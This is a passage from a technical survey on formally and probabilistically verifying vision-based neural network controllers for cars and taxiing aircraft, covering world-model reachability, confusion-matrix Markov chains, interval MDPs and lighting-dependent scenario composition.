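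Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and three steps proved 2,669. Simulations found unsafe behaviour in another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. The controller was easier to verify when it ran at 5 Hz instead of 20 Hz. Only 3.5 percent of the cells then remained undecided, although slightly more were unsafe.

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) use a piecewise linear approximation of the controller, which lets them apply continuous-time reachability tools.

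### Stochastic world models

The generators have also changed. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into a few latent variables and reconstructs them. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the latent variables, so each state produces exactly one image. Across four benchmarks, its images had 3.2 to 16.6 times less error than a cGAN's, and its reachable sets were 2 to 637 times smaller. The sets may be smaller partly because the model leaves out variation between images of the same state, which makes a system easier to verify without making it safer.

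*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reintroduces variation as physical quantities. In its colour version of the braking task, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, which ranges from 0° to 90°. A proof over this range therefore covers conditions that an engineer can name, unlike a proof over a range of cGAN noise values.

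Akinwande and colleagues' world model is a small image generator. A linear layer turns the state into a coarse grid of features, and three further stages enlarge the grid to 32 by 32 pixels. The latent variable then rescales and shifts whole channels of features and colours. Because it acts on whole channels rather than single positions, the state largely determines the shapes in the image, and the sun changes their appearance. They trained the colour model in about 30 seconds on frames from 150 drives in the simulator CARLA and tested it on frames from 50 other drives.

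In the table, pixel error is the root-mean-square error on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images.

| Task | Image model | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | generator of Katz and colleagues | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | largest world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | generator of Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
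| Braking, grey | world model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | generator of Cai and colleagues | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The braking comparison may make the world models look better than they are, because their test frames come from the same simulator set-up as their training frames. Cai and colleagues have not published the training data.

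#### How the bounds pass through the loop

The analysis starts with a box of states and the full range of latent values. It moves these through the loop as follows:

1. In the world model, it bounds each value from below and above by linear functions. Linear layers need no approximation. If a ReLU's input x can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, its output is at most u(x − l)/(u − l) and at least αx, for any α from 0 to 1. Where the model multiplies a feature by a factor that depends on the latent variable, a standard linear bound on products applies. The result is a bound on every pixel.
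2. The same rules take the pixel bounds through the perception network, which estimates the distance, and through the controller, which outputs a braking command b between 0 and 1.
3. The dynamics turn this into bounds on the next state. The car decelerates at 2.53 + 5.40b m/s². Suppose it is 12.0 to 12.6 m away at 9.0 to 9.3 m/s, and b lies between 0.5 and 0.7. After 0.05 seconds, the distance is between 11.53 and 12.15 m, and the speed is between 8.68 and 9.04 m/s.

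The braking dynamics are linear, but the taxiing aircraft's dynamics contain sines and tangents. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) handles such functions by enclosing them between linear ones, so that the bounds can pass jointly through a controller and nonlinear dynamics.

The program first simulates 5,000 random starting points in each cell and marks the whole cell unsafe if any of them leads to a crash. Otherwise, it tries to prove the cell safe by showing that the car's highest possible speed reaches zero before its lowest possible distance does. When the bounds are too loose to show this, the program adjusts the slopes α and splits the cell into smaller ones. If that fails, it unrolls several steps, or works backwards from a collision to show that none of the states reached so far can lead to it.

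| Image model | Verification by | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey cGAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| grey cGAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

For the grey cGAN, working backwards decided 3,774 of the safe cells and unrolling decided three. The program has so far analysed only three of the cells that remain undecided for the colour model.

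Most of the unsafe cells provide little information about perception. Full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 m/s², so in about 32 percent of the grid the car is too close and too fast for any controller to stop it in time.

The only benchmark with no undecided cells used the older cGAN, whose images have a structural similarity of only 0.449 to the camera frames. Akinwande and colleagues observe that such generators reproduce the average brightness of the driving scene but lose its structure, so the complete proof applies to a car that receives blurred images. The colour result uses better images but replaces the benchmark's attention network with a convolutional one. In a separate test limited to 10 GPU-hours, the program verified 120 cells for a convolutional network and 10 for an attention network of the benchmark's size, although the attention network estimated distances more than twice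 as accurately. The program also uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that its bounds account for every rounding error.

### Bounding several keypoints together

Sometimes the aim is to bound the network's own output before considering the control loop, as with a network that finds keypoints on a runway for a landing plane. Earlier verification methods checked each keypoint separately, but the plane's calculated pose depends on how the errors combine. Suppose the plane uses the gap between two runway corners to judge its distance, and can tolerate an error of at most 2 pixels in that gap. Separate limits would have to keep each corner's error within 1 pixel. A joint limit can accept a 5-pixel error in both corners, as long as both errors are in the same direction.

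*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) expresses such joint limits as linear inequalities on the vector of all keypoint errors. Its networks produce a heatmap for each keypoint and take the location of the maximum as their estimate. The method first computes a set that contains every heatmap the network could output for a given set of images. It then uses an optimisation solver to search this set for heatmaps whose maxima break the joint limit. If there are none, the network meets the limit for all the images. If the solver finds some, the result is "unknown", because the set may include heatmaps that the network never outputs. According to Luo and Liu, the method certified networks under strict limits where separate checks failed.

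The set of images consists of one original picture, several altered copies and all blends of them. Blends work well for changes in brightness or a partly hidden marking, but not for a moving camera, because blending two views of a runway produces a double exposure rather than the view from halfway between them.

### Does the model produce every real image?

Katz and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much of the real variation a trained generator covers. For each training image, they compute the distance to the closest image the generator can produce, where a distance of 1 is equivalent to turning one pixel from black to white. The generator's recall is the share of training images within a chosen distance of their closest match. Using this measure, they found that a second generator left out large parts of the dashed centreline. The worst match from the generator they used had an edge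 line at a slightly wrong angle.

High recall is useful evidence of inclusion but does not establish it. Katz and colleagues measured recall on their training images, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway, so the score does not cover snow or night. Even close matches differ in some pixels, and small pixel differences can greatly change a network's output.

One could close this gap by verifying the controller on every image within a distance r of a generated one. If every real image lay within r of a generated image for the same state, this larger set would be an abstraction. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their generator with pixel noise as future work. But r would have to be large for the braking scenes. The colour world model's average pixel error corresponds to a distance of about 6.5 per frame, equivalent to switching 43 of the frame's 3,072 colour values from 0 to 1. A set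 that wide could include images with a vehicle added or removed. A value of r estimated from samples would also hold only statistically, as with a conformance test.

Geometric models provably cover every view of the scene they describe. Santa Cruz and Shoukry criticise other abstractions of perception for being tested only on samples, but the same objection applies to the claim that a real runway looks like two white lines. The table distinguishes what each method provably covers from what it only imitates.

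| Method | Provably covers | Only imitates |
|---|---|---|
| NNLander-VeriF | ideal views of two lines, apart from the threshold | a real camera and runway |
| Image-invariant regions, interval images | all views from the given positions in one synthetic scene | the real scene |
| Abstract rendering | all views from a range of poses in one splat scene | the real scene |
| Generators of Katz and colleagues and Cai and colleagues | their own output | the simulator's camera |
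| Stochastic world models | their own output | the simulator's camera |
| Joint keypoint limits | blends of chosen images | other changes to the picture |

The methods in the first three rows are abstractions of an artificial scene and surrogates for the real one. The generators and world models are surrogates even for the simulator, so there are two steps between the proof and the road. The second step, from simulator to road, can also fail. Habeeb and colleagues cite track tests by Fremont and others in which 93.3 percent of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. Of the runs that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 percent were unsafe on the track.

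Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their world models to the camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* has the same limitation and suggests a statistical bound on how far the real and modelled trajectories can diverge.

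## From a detector's confusion matrix to the probability of meeting a specification

A camera model has to produce images because the network takes images as input. One can also leave the images out and record only how often the network reports each class when a given class is really there. Engineers call a table of these frequencies a confusion matrix and routinely use it to summarise test results. Johnson and Kress-Gazit's early method assumed that the sensor's error probabilities were known. Badithela and colleagues take them from a confusion matrix and calculate the probability that a car meets an LTL specification. Their example uses this matrix:

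| Reported | Pedestrian there | Other object there | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

Each column adds up to 1. The classifier's recall for pedestrians, the share of real pedestrians that it reports as pedestrians, is 10/15.

### Building the Markov chain

The road has 65 cells, with a crosswalk at cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 if a pedestrian is at the crosswalk. The car's state is its cell and its speed in cells per step, and the speed can change by at most 1 per step. At every step the classifier labels what is at the crosswalk as "pedestrian", "object" or "nothing", and the car acts on the latest label. If the label is "pedestrian", the car follows a correct-by-construction controller that stops it in cell 56. If the label is "object", the car slows to speed 1. If the label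 is "nothing", it accelerates to its maximum speed.

The method turns this into a Markov chain, a model whose next state is drawn at random given the current one:

1. Fix what is really at the crosswalk. This selects one column of the matrix.
2. Take a state of the car and a possible report, and work out which state the controller moves the car to.
3. Add the report's probability to the transition between the two states. If two reports lead to the same next state, their probabilities add up.
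4. Repeat this for every state and every report.
5. Give the chain and the formula to a probabilistic model checker. Badithela and colleagues use one called Storm. It computes the probability that a run from a given starting state satisfies the formula.

The probability applies to the true trace, because the formula's propositions refer to the car's actual position and to what is actually at the crosswalk. Each column of the confusion matrix gives a separate probability, one each for a pedestrian, an object and an empty crosswalk. If the frequencies of these three cases are known, they can be used as weights to average the probabilities.

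Badithela and colleagues prove that the chain gives the right probability, which they define by taking the matrix entry as the chance of each report and multiplying these chances across steps. The theorem therefore shows that the chain is constructed correctly, but not whether a real detector's errors behave this way.

### Braking from speed 10

Suppose a pedestrian is at the crosswalk and the car starts in cell 1 at speed 10. If it slows by 1 at every step, it covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells and stops in cell 56. It has no cell to spare, so it has to brake at every step.

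In the first nine steps, the reports "pedestrian" and "object" both make the car slow down, and together they have a probability of 12/15. At the tenth step the car is in cell 55 at speed 1. The report "object" would now keep it moving, so only "pedestrian" will do, with a probability of 10/15. The probability of stopping in the right cell is

(12/15)⁹ × (10/15) ≈ 0.134 × 0.667 ≈ 0.0895

The paper prints 0.895, ten times the correct value of 0.0895. With a classifier that recognises the pedestrian in two frames out of three, this car stops about 9 percent of the time. For it to stop 99 percent of the time, the chance of a harmful report would have to be about 0.1 percent per frame.

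A slow car is much more likely to meet the specification. If its maximum speed is 1, it can stop in one step, so only the report in cell 55 matters and the probability is 10/15, or 67 percent. At intermediate speeds, the car can make up for some wrong reports by braking later.

These figures count the runs in which the car stops, whether or not it would stay stopped. The rule applies at every step, and the pedestrian in this model never leaves. If the waiting car kept acting on new reports, a false report of "nothing" would eventually send it onto the crosswalk, so the probability of obeying the rule forever would be zero.

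### Why higher recall does not help every requirement

Most detectors have an adjustable threshold. Lowering it raises recall but usually lowers precision, the share of pedestrian reports that are correct. Developers of safety-critical systems often favour recall, since missing a pedestrian seems worse than reporting one who isn't there. Badithela and colleagues tested this preference by constructing confusion matrices for several pairs of precision and recall and running the crosswalk model with a maximum speed of 5. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop, whether or not there was a pedestrian.

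With a maximum speed of 1, the last report decides everything, so one can work out the effect by hand from the paper's formula for these matrices. The two settings below are made up for illustration:

| Recall | Precision | Stops for a pedestrian | Drives on if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 70% | 96% |

In the experiment, the car also made needless stops more often for a harmless object than at an empty crosswalk. The controller for objects slows the car to speed 1, and at that speed a single false detection of a pedestrian is enough to stop it. This effect comes from the controller, so a table of error rates alone would not reveal it.

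### Counting propositions instead of objects

An ordinary confusion matrix counts every object equally, but a car needs to detect only one person in a group of ten to stop for the group. Suppose a detector finds five of the ten people in one frame and the only person present in another. It has found 6 of 11 pedestrians, or 55 percent, but it has correctly reported "there is a pedestrian" in both frames.

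*Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) therefore replaces the object classes with sets of true propositions. With the propositions *ped* ("there is a pedestrian") and *obs* ("there is another object"), a frame belongs to one of four classes: {}, {*ped*}, {*obs*} or {*ped*, *obs*}. Each frame adds one count to the matrix, however many objects it shows. The paper also divides the distance from the car into 10 m bands and compiles a separate matrix for each band. At every step, the Markov chain uses the matrix for the car's current distance from the crosswalk.

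They evaluated YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, on front-camera images from 85 scenes of nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and has labels for two frames per second. These are the results for objects within 10 m:

| | Counted by object | Counted by frame |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 31 of 152 (20%) | 22 of 81 (27%) |
| Other objects | 165 of 830 (20%) | 158 of 468 (34%) |

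The right-hand column leaves out 20 frames that contained both kinds of object. YOLOv3 never reported both, and in 11 of these frames it reported neither.

The probability of meeting the specification was around 20 percent for a maximum speed of 1 and lower at higher speeds. At low speeds, dividing the matrix by distance roughly doubled the probability, probably because a slow car decides close to the crosswalk, where the detector works better than average. Counting propositions raised the probability again. Badithela and colleagues describe the new matrices as less conservative, but the higher probabilities come only from a different way of counting, with the same car and detector.

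They also attribute the low figures to YOLOv3's use of a single camera, its training on other images, and the lack of object tracking between frames. When they generated random confusion matrices, the probability of meeting the specification came close to 1 once recall for pedestrians exceeded 99 percent.

The evaluation is weaker on needless stops because Badithela and colleagues ignored detections that matched no labelled object. The column for an empty crosswalk therefore contains no errors, even if the detector reported pedestrians who weren't there. The stopping rule, as printed in 2023, constrains only the cell before the crosswalk, so a fast car that jumps over this cell in one step would satisfy it. The 2021 version includes all the later cells, which prevents this.

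#### How coarse the propositions may be

Counting by proposition can also make a detector look better than it is. If one pedestrian is on the crosswalk and another is behind the car, a detector that finds only the one behind the car still gets "there is a pedestrian within 10 m" right, and the frame counts as a success.

*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of the 2024 thesis *Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems*, divides each distance band into patches about as wide as a car and checks the propositions in every patch. It runs PointPillars, a detector for lidar (laser-based distance measurements), on 6,019 nuScenes samples. Within 10 m, PointPillars correctly classified 72 percent of the cases with only pedestrians when the whole band counted as one case, and 65 percent when each patch counted separately. In the crosswalk model, the probability of stopping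 for a pedestrian computed from patches lay between the values computed from whole bands and from single objects.

The right patch size depends on the planner. If the planner only distinguishes "something ahead" from "nothing ahead", using finer patches means penalising errors that would not affect its decision. According to the chapter, even with the better detector the results are low compared with the safety levels often expected of such systems, which allow between one failure in a million and one in a billion.

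### From a required probability to a required detector

An engineer choosing a detector needs to do the calculation in reverse, to find how high a class's true-positive rate (its recall) must be for the car to stop with a given probability. The contract division in *Pacti* gives the required rate, and in the crosswalk example it reduces to one line of algebra.

The system's contract covers distances d from 1 to 10 units and requires that the probability of behaving correctly towards a pedestrian be at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d). The controller's contract states that this probability is at least 1.58·TP − 0.622, where TP is the true-positive rate for pedestrians and must be at least 0.6. The car meets the system's contract if the controller's lower bound is at least as high as the requirement:

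1.58·TP − 0.622 ≥ 0.99(1 − 0.1d), so TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d

| Distance d | Required probability | Required true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.60 |

At 10 units the system's contract requires nothing, and the rate of 0.60 comes only from the range where the controller's contract applies. The same is true of other objects and empty crosswalks at every distance, so the only demanding requirement concerns pedestrians.

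The controller's contract is less certain than the algebra because it was fitted to samples. The tool's developers took several true-positive rates, sampled different ways of dividing the misses between "object" and "nothing", and used the Markov chain to compute the probability of success for each. They then fitted the highest straight line that stays below all the results. The success probability for a matrix they did not sample could fall below this line. The line also understates how well good detectors perform. At a true-positive rate of 1 it guarantees a probability of only 0.958, so no detector could pass if the system's contract required 0.99 at close range. The fit also assumes that a detector's true-positive rate stays constant throughout the approach, whereas the table suggests that the rate rises as the car gets closer.

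### A detector that misses the same pedestrian in every frame

The Markov chain draws a new report at every step, although errors in video tend to persist from frame to frame. Suppose instead that the detector gives each pedestrian the same report in every frame, with 10 out of 15 always reported as "pedestrian", 2 as "object" and 3 as "nothing". This detector has the same confusion matrix as the one above, and therefore the same Markov chain.

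The table compares this detector with one whose errors are independent, using two cars. The first car brakes from speed 10 as before. The second has enough room to need only one correct report in ten frames, and it remembers that report.

| | Independent errors | Same report in every frame |
|---|---|---|
| Car that must brake at every step | 9% | 67% |
| Car that needs one correct report in ten | 99.998% | 67% |

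The chain underestimates the first car's safety and overestimates the second's, so its result is neither a lower nor an upper bound on safety. The error is more dangerous for the second car, which resembles a well-designed vehicle. The chain would predict one failure in about 59,000 encounters, but the car actually fails in one in three.

Detectors lie somewhere between these extremes. *High-temporal-resolution event-based vehicle detection and tracking* (2022) reports that YOLOv3 may find an object in some consecutive frames and miss it in others. But *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a nuScenes scene in which the vehicle directly ahead went undetected for 38 frames. In 84 minutes of lidar recordings, *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) found three serious misses totaling 17 frames, or about 12 missed frames but only two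 missed events per hour. If the 17 errors had been independent, they would have been very unlikely to fall into three groups.

In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. With short gaps, the car could avoid a collision even when the detection rate was low.

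Tracking should improve the results, according to *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, but it can bridge only short gaps in detection. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

A tracker can go wrong by treating missed detections as independent. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gives the example of a car that a lidar detector misses for three steps, probably because the car is far away and its black paint absorbs the laser light. Before the gap, the tracker calculates a 99.9 percent probability that the car exists. If it models misses as independent, with a 5 percent chance at each step, that probability drops to 11 percent after the gap, although the car is still there.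 If it instead allows for objects that stay undetectable for a while, the probability after the gap is 87.5 percent.

Motro and Ghosh achieve this by adding one bit to each object's state, which records whether the object is currently detectable and changes as a Markov chain. *PEM* (2023), a model of perception errors for simulated driving tests, represents detection in a similar way. The same bit would fit into the crosswalk model but would double the number of states. Suppose a detected pedestrian has a 95 percent chance of staying detected in the next frame, and a missed one has a 10 percent chance of becoming detected. Recall is still two thirds in the long run, but the chance of at least one detection in ten frames is 87 percent instead of 99.998 percent. A confusion matrix doesn't contain these two probabilities, so testers have to measure them on video. *Decision-Level Error Attribution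 and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) accordingly recommends reporting missed dangers per event, as well as error rates over blocks of time.

### A still scene and a representative test set

The crosswalk scene is static. With moving pedestrians, the chain would also need probabilities for their movements, which testing the detector doesn't provide. Badithela and colleagues propose to handle this in future work with a set of possible models of the surroundings, each with a probability.

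They also assume perfect localisation, meaning that the car gets the crosswalk's position from a map and can always determine whether a detected person is standing on it. A detector may find a person on the crosswalk but place them on the pavement. The matrix can count this as a correct detection even though the car drives on. If this happened to 5 percent of correct detections, a detector with a measured recall of 90 percent would detect and correctly place only 85.5 percent of the people on the crosswalk.

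Finally, the matrix has to describe the conditions in which the car will drive. Suppose a test set has 90 percent daytime images, with 99 percent recall, and 10 percent night-time images, with 50 percent recall. The combined recall is 94.1 percent. For a car that needs ten correct reports in a row, the chain then gives a 54 percent chance of success. If errors are independent within each condition, the real chance is 90 percent by day and 0.1 percent at night, so the combined figure is wrong for every trip. Because the light usually stays the same during an approach, the figure is also wrong as an average over trips, which would be 81 percent with the same mix of day and night.

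Separate matrices for day and night would solve this particular problem. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate Markov chain for each environmental condition, and extends confusion matrices to estimates of quantities other than the system's own state. But the conditions have to include whatever affects the detector, and splitting the data further leaves fewer images per matrix. The nuScenes matrix for pedestrians within 10 m is already based on just 81 frames without other objects, taken half a second apart, so many of them probably show the same people. The method treats the resulting 27 percent as exact, although confidence intervals could account for the sample size.

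## Probabilistic models of perception that err on the safe side

YOLOv3's figure of 27 percent for nearby pedestrians comes from only 81 frames. Even if the frames are independent, the true rate could be between about 18 and 38 percent at 95 percent confidence. A Markov chain built from the single figure can therefore be too optimistic, and so can the probability that a model checker computes from it.

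### An aircraft that follows a taxiway

*Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. The model sorts distance into five ranges (centre, left, far left, right, far right) and heading into three (straight, left, right). The aircraft fails if it strays more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35° away from it.

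As in the crosswalk example, confusion matrices give the probability of each estimate for each true position, here based on 11,108 images. When the aircraft was heading straight, TaxiNet's estimate was "straight" in 67.5 percent of the images, "left" in 30.4 percent and "right" in 2.1 percent. The controller turns right when the estimate is "left". In the resulting Markov chain, an aircraft that is on the centreline and heading straight makes a needless turn in 39 percent of control steps.

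The system can also check the network while it runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues used decision trees to find patterns of neuron values that, in a separate set of 5,554 images, occurred only when TaxiNet was wrong by more than 1 m or 5°. If a new image produces one of these patterns, the system discards it and takes another. After ten discards in a row, it hands control to a fail-safe such as the pilot. (For the same aircraft, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives a monitor that watches the sequence of estimates instead.)

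The check discarded 17.9 percent of the images. On the rest, accuracy rose from 62.4 to 65.8 percent for distance and from 70 to 76 percent for heading, but for aircraft somewhat to the right of the centreline, the share of correct distance estimates fell from 65.8 to 62.8 percent.

Păsăreanu and colleagues computed the error probabilities with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, and plotted them for different run lengths. The transition probabilities that Păsăreanu and colleagues list in the extended version of the paper give the following values for an aircraft that starts on the centreline, heading straight:

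| Control steps | Check | Leaves the taxiway | Turns too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 3 | yes | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 10 | no | 7.9% | 9.6% |
| 10 | yes | 4.6% | 4.5% |

The check roughly halves the risk, but the risk is still far too high for an airport. The system was at an early stage, and Păsăreanu and colleagues write that their industrial partner cared more about trends than about exact probabilities.

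All these figures treat the matrix entries as exact. To drop that assumption, Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a tool that takes the counts behind each entry and returns a confidence interval for the probability of failure. For example, TaxiNet mistook a left heading for a straight one in 91 of 2,101 images, which gives an estimated error rate of 4.3 percent and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3.5 to 5.3 percent. FACT first derives a formula for the failure probability in terms of the unknown entries, then searches for its lowest and highest values. The formula grows quickly with the length of the run, so FACT could handle only three control steps within two hours, whereas PRISM needed less than a tenth of a second for 29 steps with exact entries.

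To obtain even that result, Păsăreanu and colleagues left out every confusion absent from the data. TaxiNet never classified a far-left aircraft as being on the right, but the data contain only 398 far-left images, so a true rate of 0.75 percent for this confusion would still be plausible. In the one shorter case where they could include such confusions, the interval hardly changed.

### Ranges instead of probabilities

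Interval Markov decision processes (interval MDPs) build the uncertainty into the model by giving each transition a range of possible probabilities instead of a single one. For example, a model might have two states, "no miss so far" and "missed". At each step, the system moves from the first state to the second with a probability between 1 and 3 percent, and otherwise stays where it is. Once it reaches "missed", it stays there.

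A model checker computes the lowest and highest probability of meeting the requirement over all values in the ranges. Here the requirement is to get through 50 steps without a miss. The worst case is a rate of 3 percent at every step and the best case is 1 percent, so the probability lies between

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22 and 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

The rate may also change from step to step, as long as it stays in the range.

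An interval MDP can also contain choices, which is useful when a model divides continuous positions into cells. A car in one cell might reach either of two neighbouring cells, depending on where in the cell it started. The model includes both as options without assigning them probabilities, and the model checker uses the worse one.

### Error rates that vary inside a cell

Suppose a detector finds an obstacle 62 percent of the time at 30 m, 50 percent at 35 m and 38 percent at 40 m. A model with one cell for 30 to 40 m would use about 50 percent throughout. More data would make this average more precise, but it would still be wrong at both ends of the cell.

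Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, account for this variation as well as for the limited amount of data. They call a model conservative if the lowest probability of safety it gives is no higher than the true one. Their method builds the perception part as follows:

1. Divide the states into cells, and count how often the detector finds the obstacle in each.
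2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval [l, u] for each cell's average detection rate. This standard interval contains the true rate at least as often as it promises.
3. Fit a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped function, to the detection rate over all the data. Let δ be the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in the cell.
4. Use [l − δ, u + δ] as the cell's range.

The average rate in a cell lies between the lowest and highest rates there. If these differ by at most δ, every state's rate is within δ of the average, so the widened range covers every state in the cell. In the example above, δ is about 24 percentage points, so even if the average is known to be exactly 50 percent, the range runs from 26 to 74 percent. This is twice as wide as it would need to be if the method assumed that the average lies midway between the lowest and highest rates.

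The ranges for all 42 cells have to be right at once. Under the union bound, 95 percent confidence that they are requires 99.88 percent confidence in each. Smaller cells reduce δ but leave fewer images per cell, which widens the intervals from step 2.

The second half of the model describes the controller and the dynamics. For each cell and each report from the detector, it lists every cell the car could reach next. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that joining the two halves gives a conservative model of the whole system. The detection rate at any real state lies in the range for its cell, and whichever report the detector gives, the real next state lies in one of the listed cells. The interval MDP can therefore reproduce each real step, and the true probability of safety lies between the lowest and highest values the model checker finds. Because the ranges come from data, this conclusion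 holds with the chosen confidence.

#### Results for emergency braking

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on a car that must stop at least 5 m from a stationary obstacle, a red Toyota Prius in CARLA. At each time step, the car brakes lightly or fully, depending on its speed and distance, but only if the detector YOLO11 reports the obstacle. To build the model, they drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s, which produced 181,000 labelled images. They then ran the actual braking system 500 times from 50 m away at 20 m/s. It crashed 330 times, so the true probability of safety is between about 30 and 38 percent.

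They compared four ways of building the perception model:

| Perception model | Contains the true probability of safety |
|---|---|
| Point estimates, as in the work of Badithela and colleagues | never |
| Confidence intervals without widening | only with small cells |
| Confidence intervals of the logistic curve itself | not with small cells |
| Confidence intervals widened by δ | at every cell size tested |

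With large cells, the full method's bounds were very loose. In a second experiment with an artificial detector, multiplying δ by 0.7 still gave bounds that contained the true value.

The proof assumes that δ is large enough, and δ comes from a fitted curve. If a detector failed only between 22 and 23 m, perhaps because of a reflection, a smooth curve would hardly show it. Cleaveland and colleagues state this assumption and report that it largely held in their experiments.

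The confidence intervals also treat the 181,000 images as independent, although they come from 500 approaches to the same car. Each approach contributed about 360 images, or roughly nine for every 5 m. If images from the same approach tend to succeed or fail together, a cell with over 4,000 images may contain little more information than 500 independent ones. Its confidence interval should then be almost three times as wide.

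### One model for each lighting condition

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* divides the taxiway images by brightness and gives each condition its own Markov chain. TaxiNet's accuracy for heading was 91 percent in bright images and 54 percent in dark ones. The paper joins the two chains in whatever order the lighting conditions occur.

A scenario consists of one condition and a fixed number of steps, here 20. Two tables summarise it:

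- b lists the probability of failing during the scenario for each starting state.
- A lists the probability of finishing without failure in each possible end state, again for each starting state.

If one scenario has tables A₁ and b₁ and the next has A₂ and b₂, the probability of failing somewhere in the sequence is

b₁ + A₁b₂

The aircraft can fail in the first scenario, or survive it and fail in the second. The method computes each scenario's tables once and can then combine them for a sequence of any length. Computing the tables for the aircraft took about 80 seconds in total.

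The table shows failure probabilities over two scenarios, or 40 steps. The aircraft has at least a 90 percent probability of starting on the centreline and heading straight. The calculation assigns the other 10 percent to the starting states that raise the failure probability most.

| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
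| dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| one chain for all images | 30.7% |

The single chain overstates the risk in good light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half. It models the light as if it were chosen again at every step. The separate chains keep the light constant for 20 steps, so they capture one important reason errors persist from frame to frame.

If nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance, a general rule still gives a bound. It requires a condition φ on the probabilities of the starting states such that, in every scenario:

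- starting from φ, the probability of failure is at most ε, and
- the systems that survive satisfy φ again at the end.

Suppose each scenario fails with a probability of at most ε whenever the distribution of its starting states satisfies a condition φ, and the runs that don't fail end in a distribution that also satisfies φ. Then a sequence of k scenarios, in any order, fails with a probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For example, suppose a scenario has two starting states, with failure probabilities of 20 and 10 percent, and φ limits the probability of starting in either state to 70 percent. The worst starting distribution puts 70 percent on the riskier state, so ε = 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17 percent. If the runs that don't fail still satisfy φ, a sequence of three such scenarios fails with a probability of at most 43 percent.

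For the aircraft in bright light, the paper proves the rule with ε = 0.01, so a run of ten scenarios fails at most 9.6 percent of the time. For any mixture of bright and dark, it uses ε = 0.306, and the bound on failure reaches 84 percent after five scenarios. That bound is too high to support a safety claim, but it shows which condition to exclude. Similarly, for a simulated race car that uses lidar, the bound was 74 percent per segment on tracks made of any segments, but fell to 13 percent without left turns.

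The method uses point estimates for each condition and assumes that the condition and the cell together determine how often each estimate occurs. Dusk would need its own data, and a gradual change from day to night does not fit a list of separate conditions.

### Checking the model against a new environment

An airport that opens a second taxiway would want to know whether the old analysis still applies there. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) separate this question from the safety proof. They first build an interval MDP from data collected in the original environment, using Clopper–Pearson intervals, and compute a lower bound 1 − β on the probability that a run meets the requirement. This gives a guarantee with two levels:

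With confidence 1 − α in the data, the system meets the requirement in at least a share 1 − β of its runs.

β concerns runs of one system, while α concerns the data set. If engineers repeated the data collection many times, at most a fraction α of the data sets would lead to a model that fails to contain the real system.

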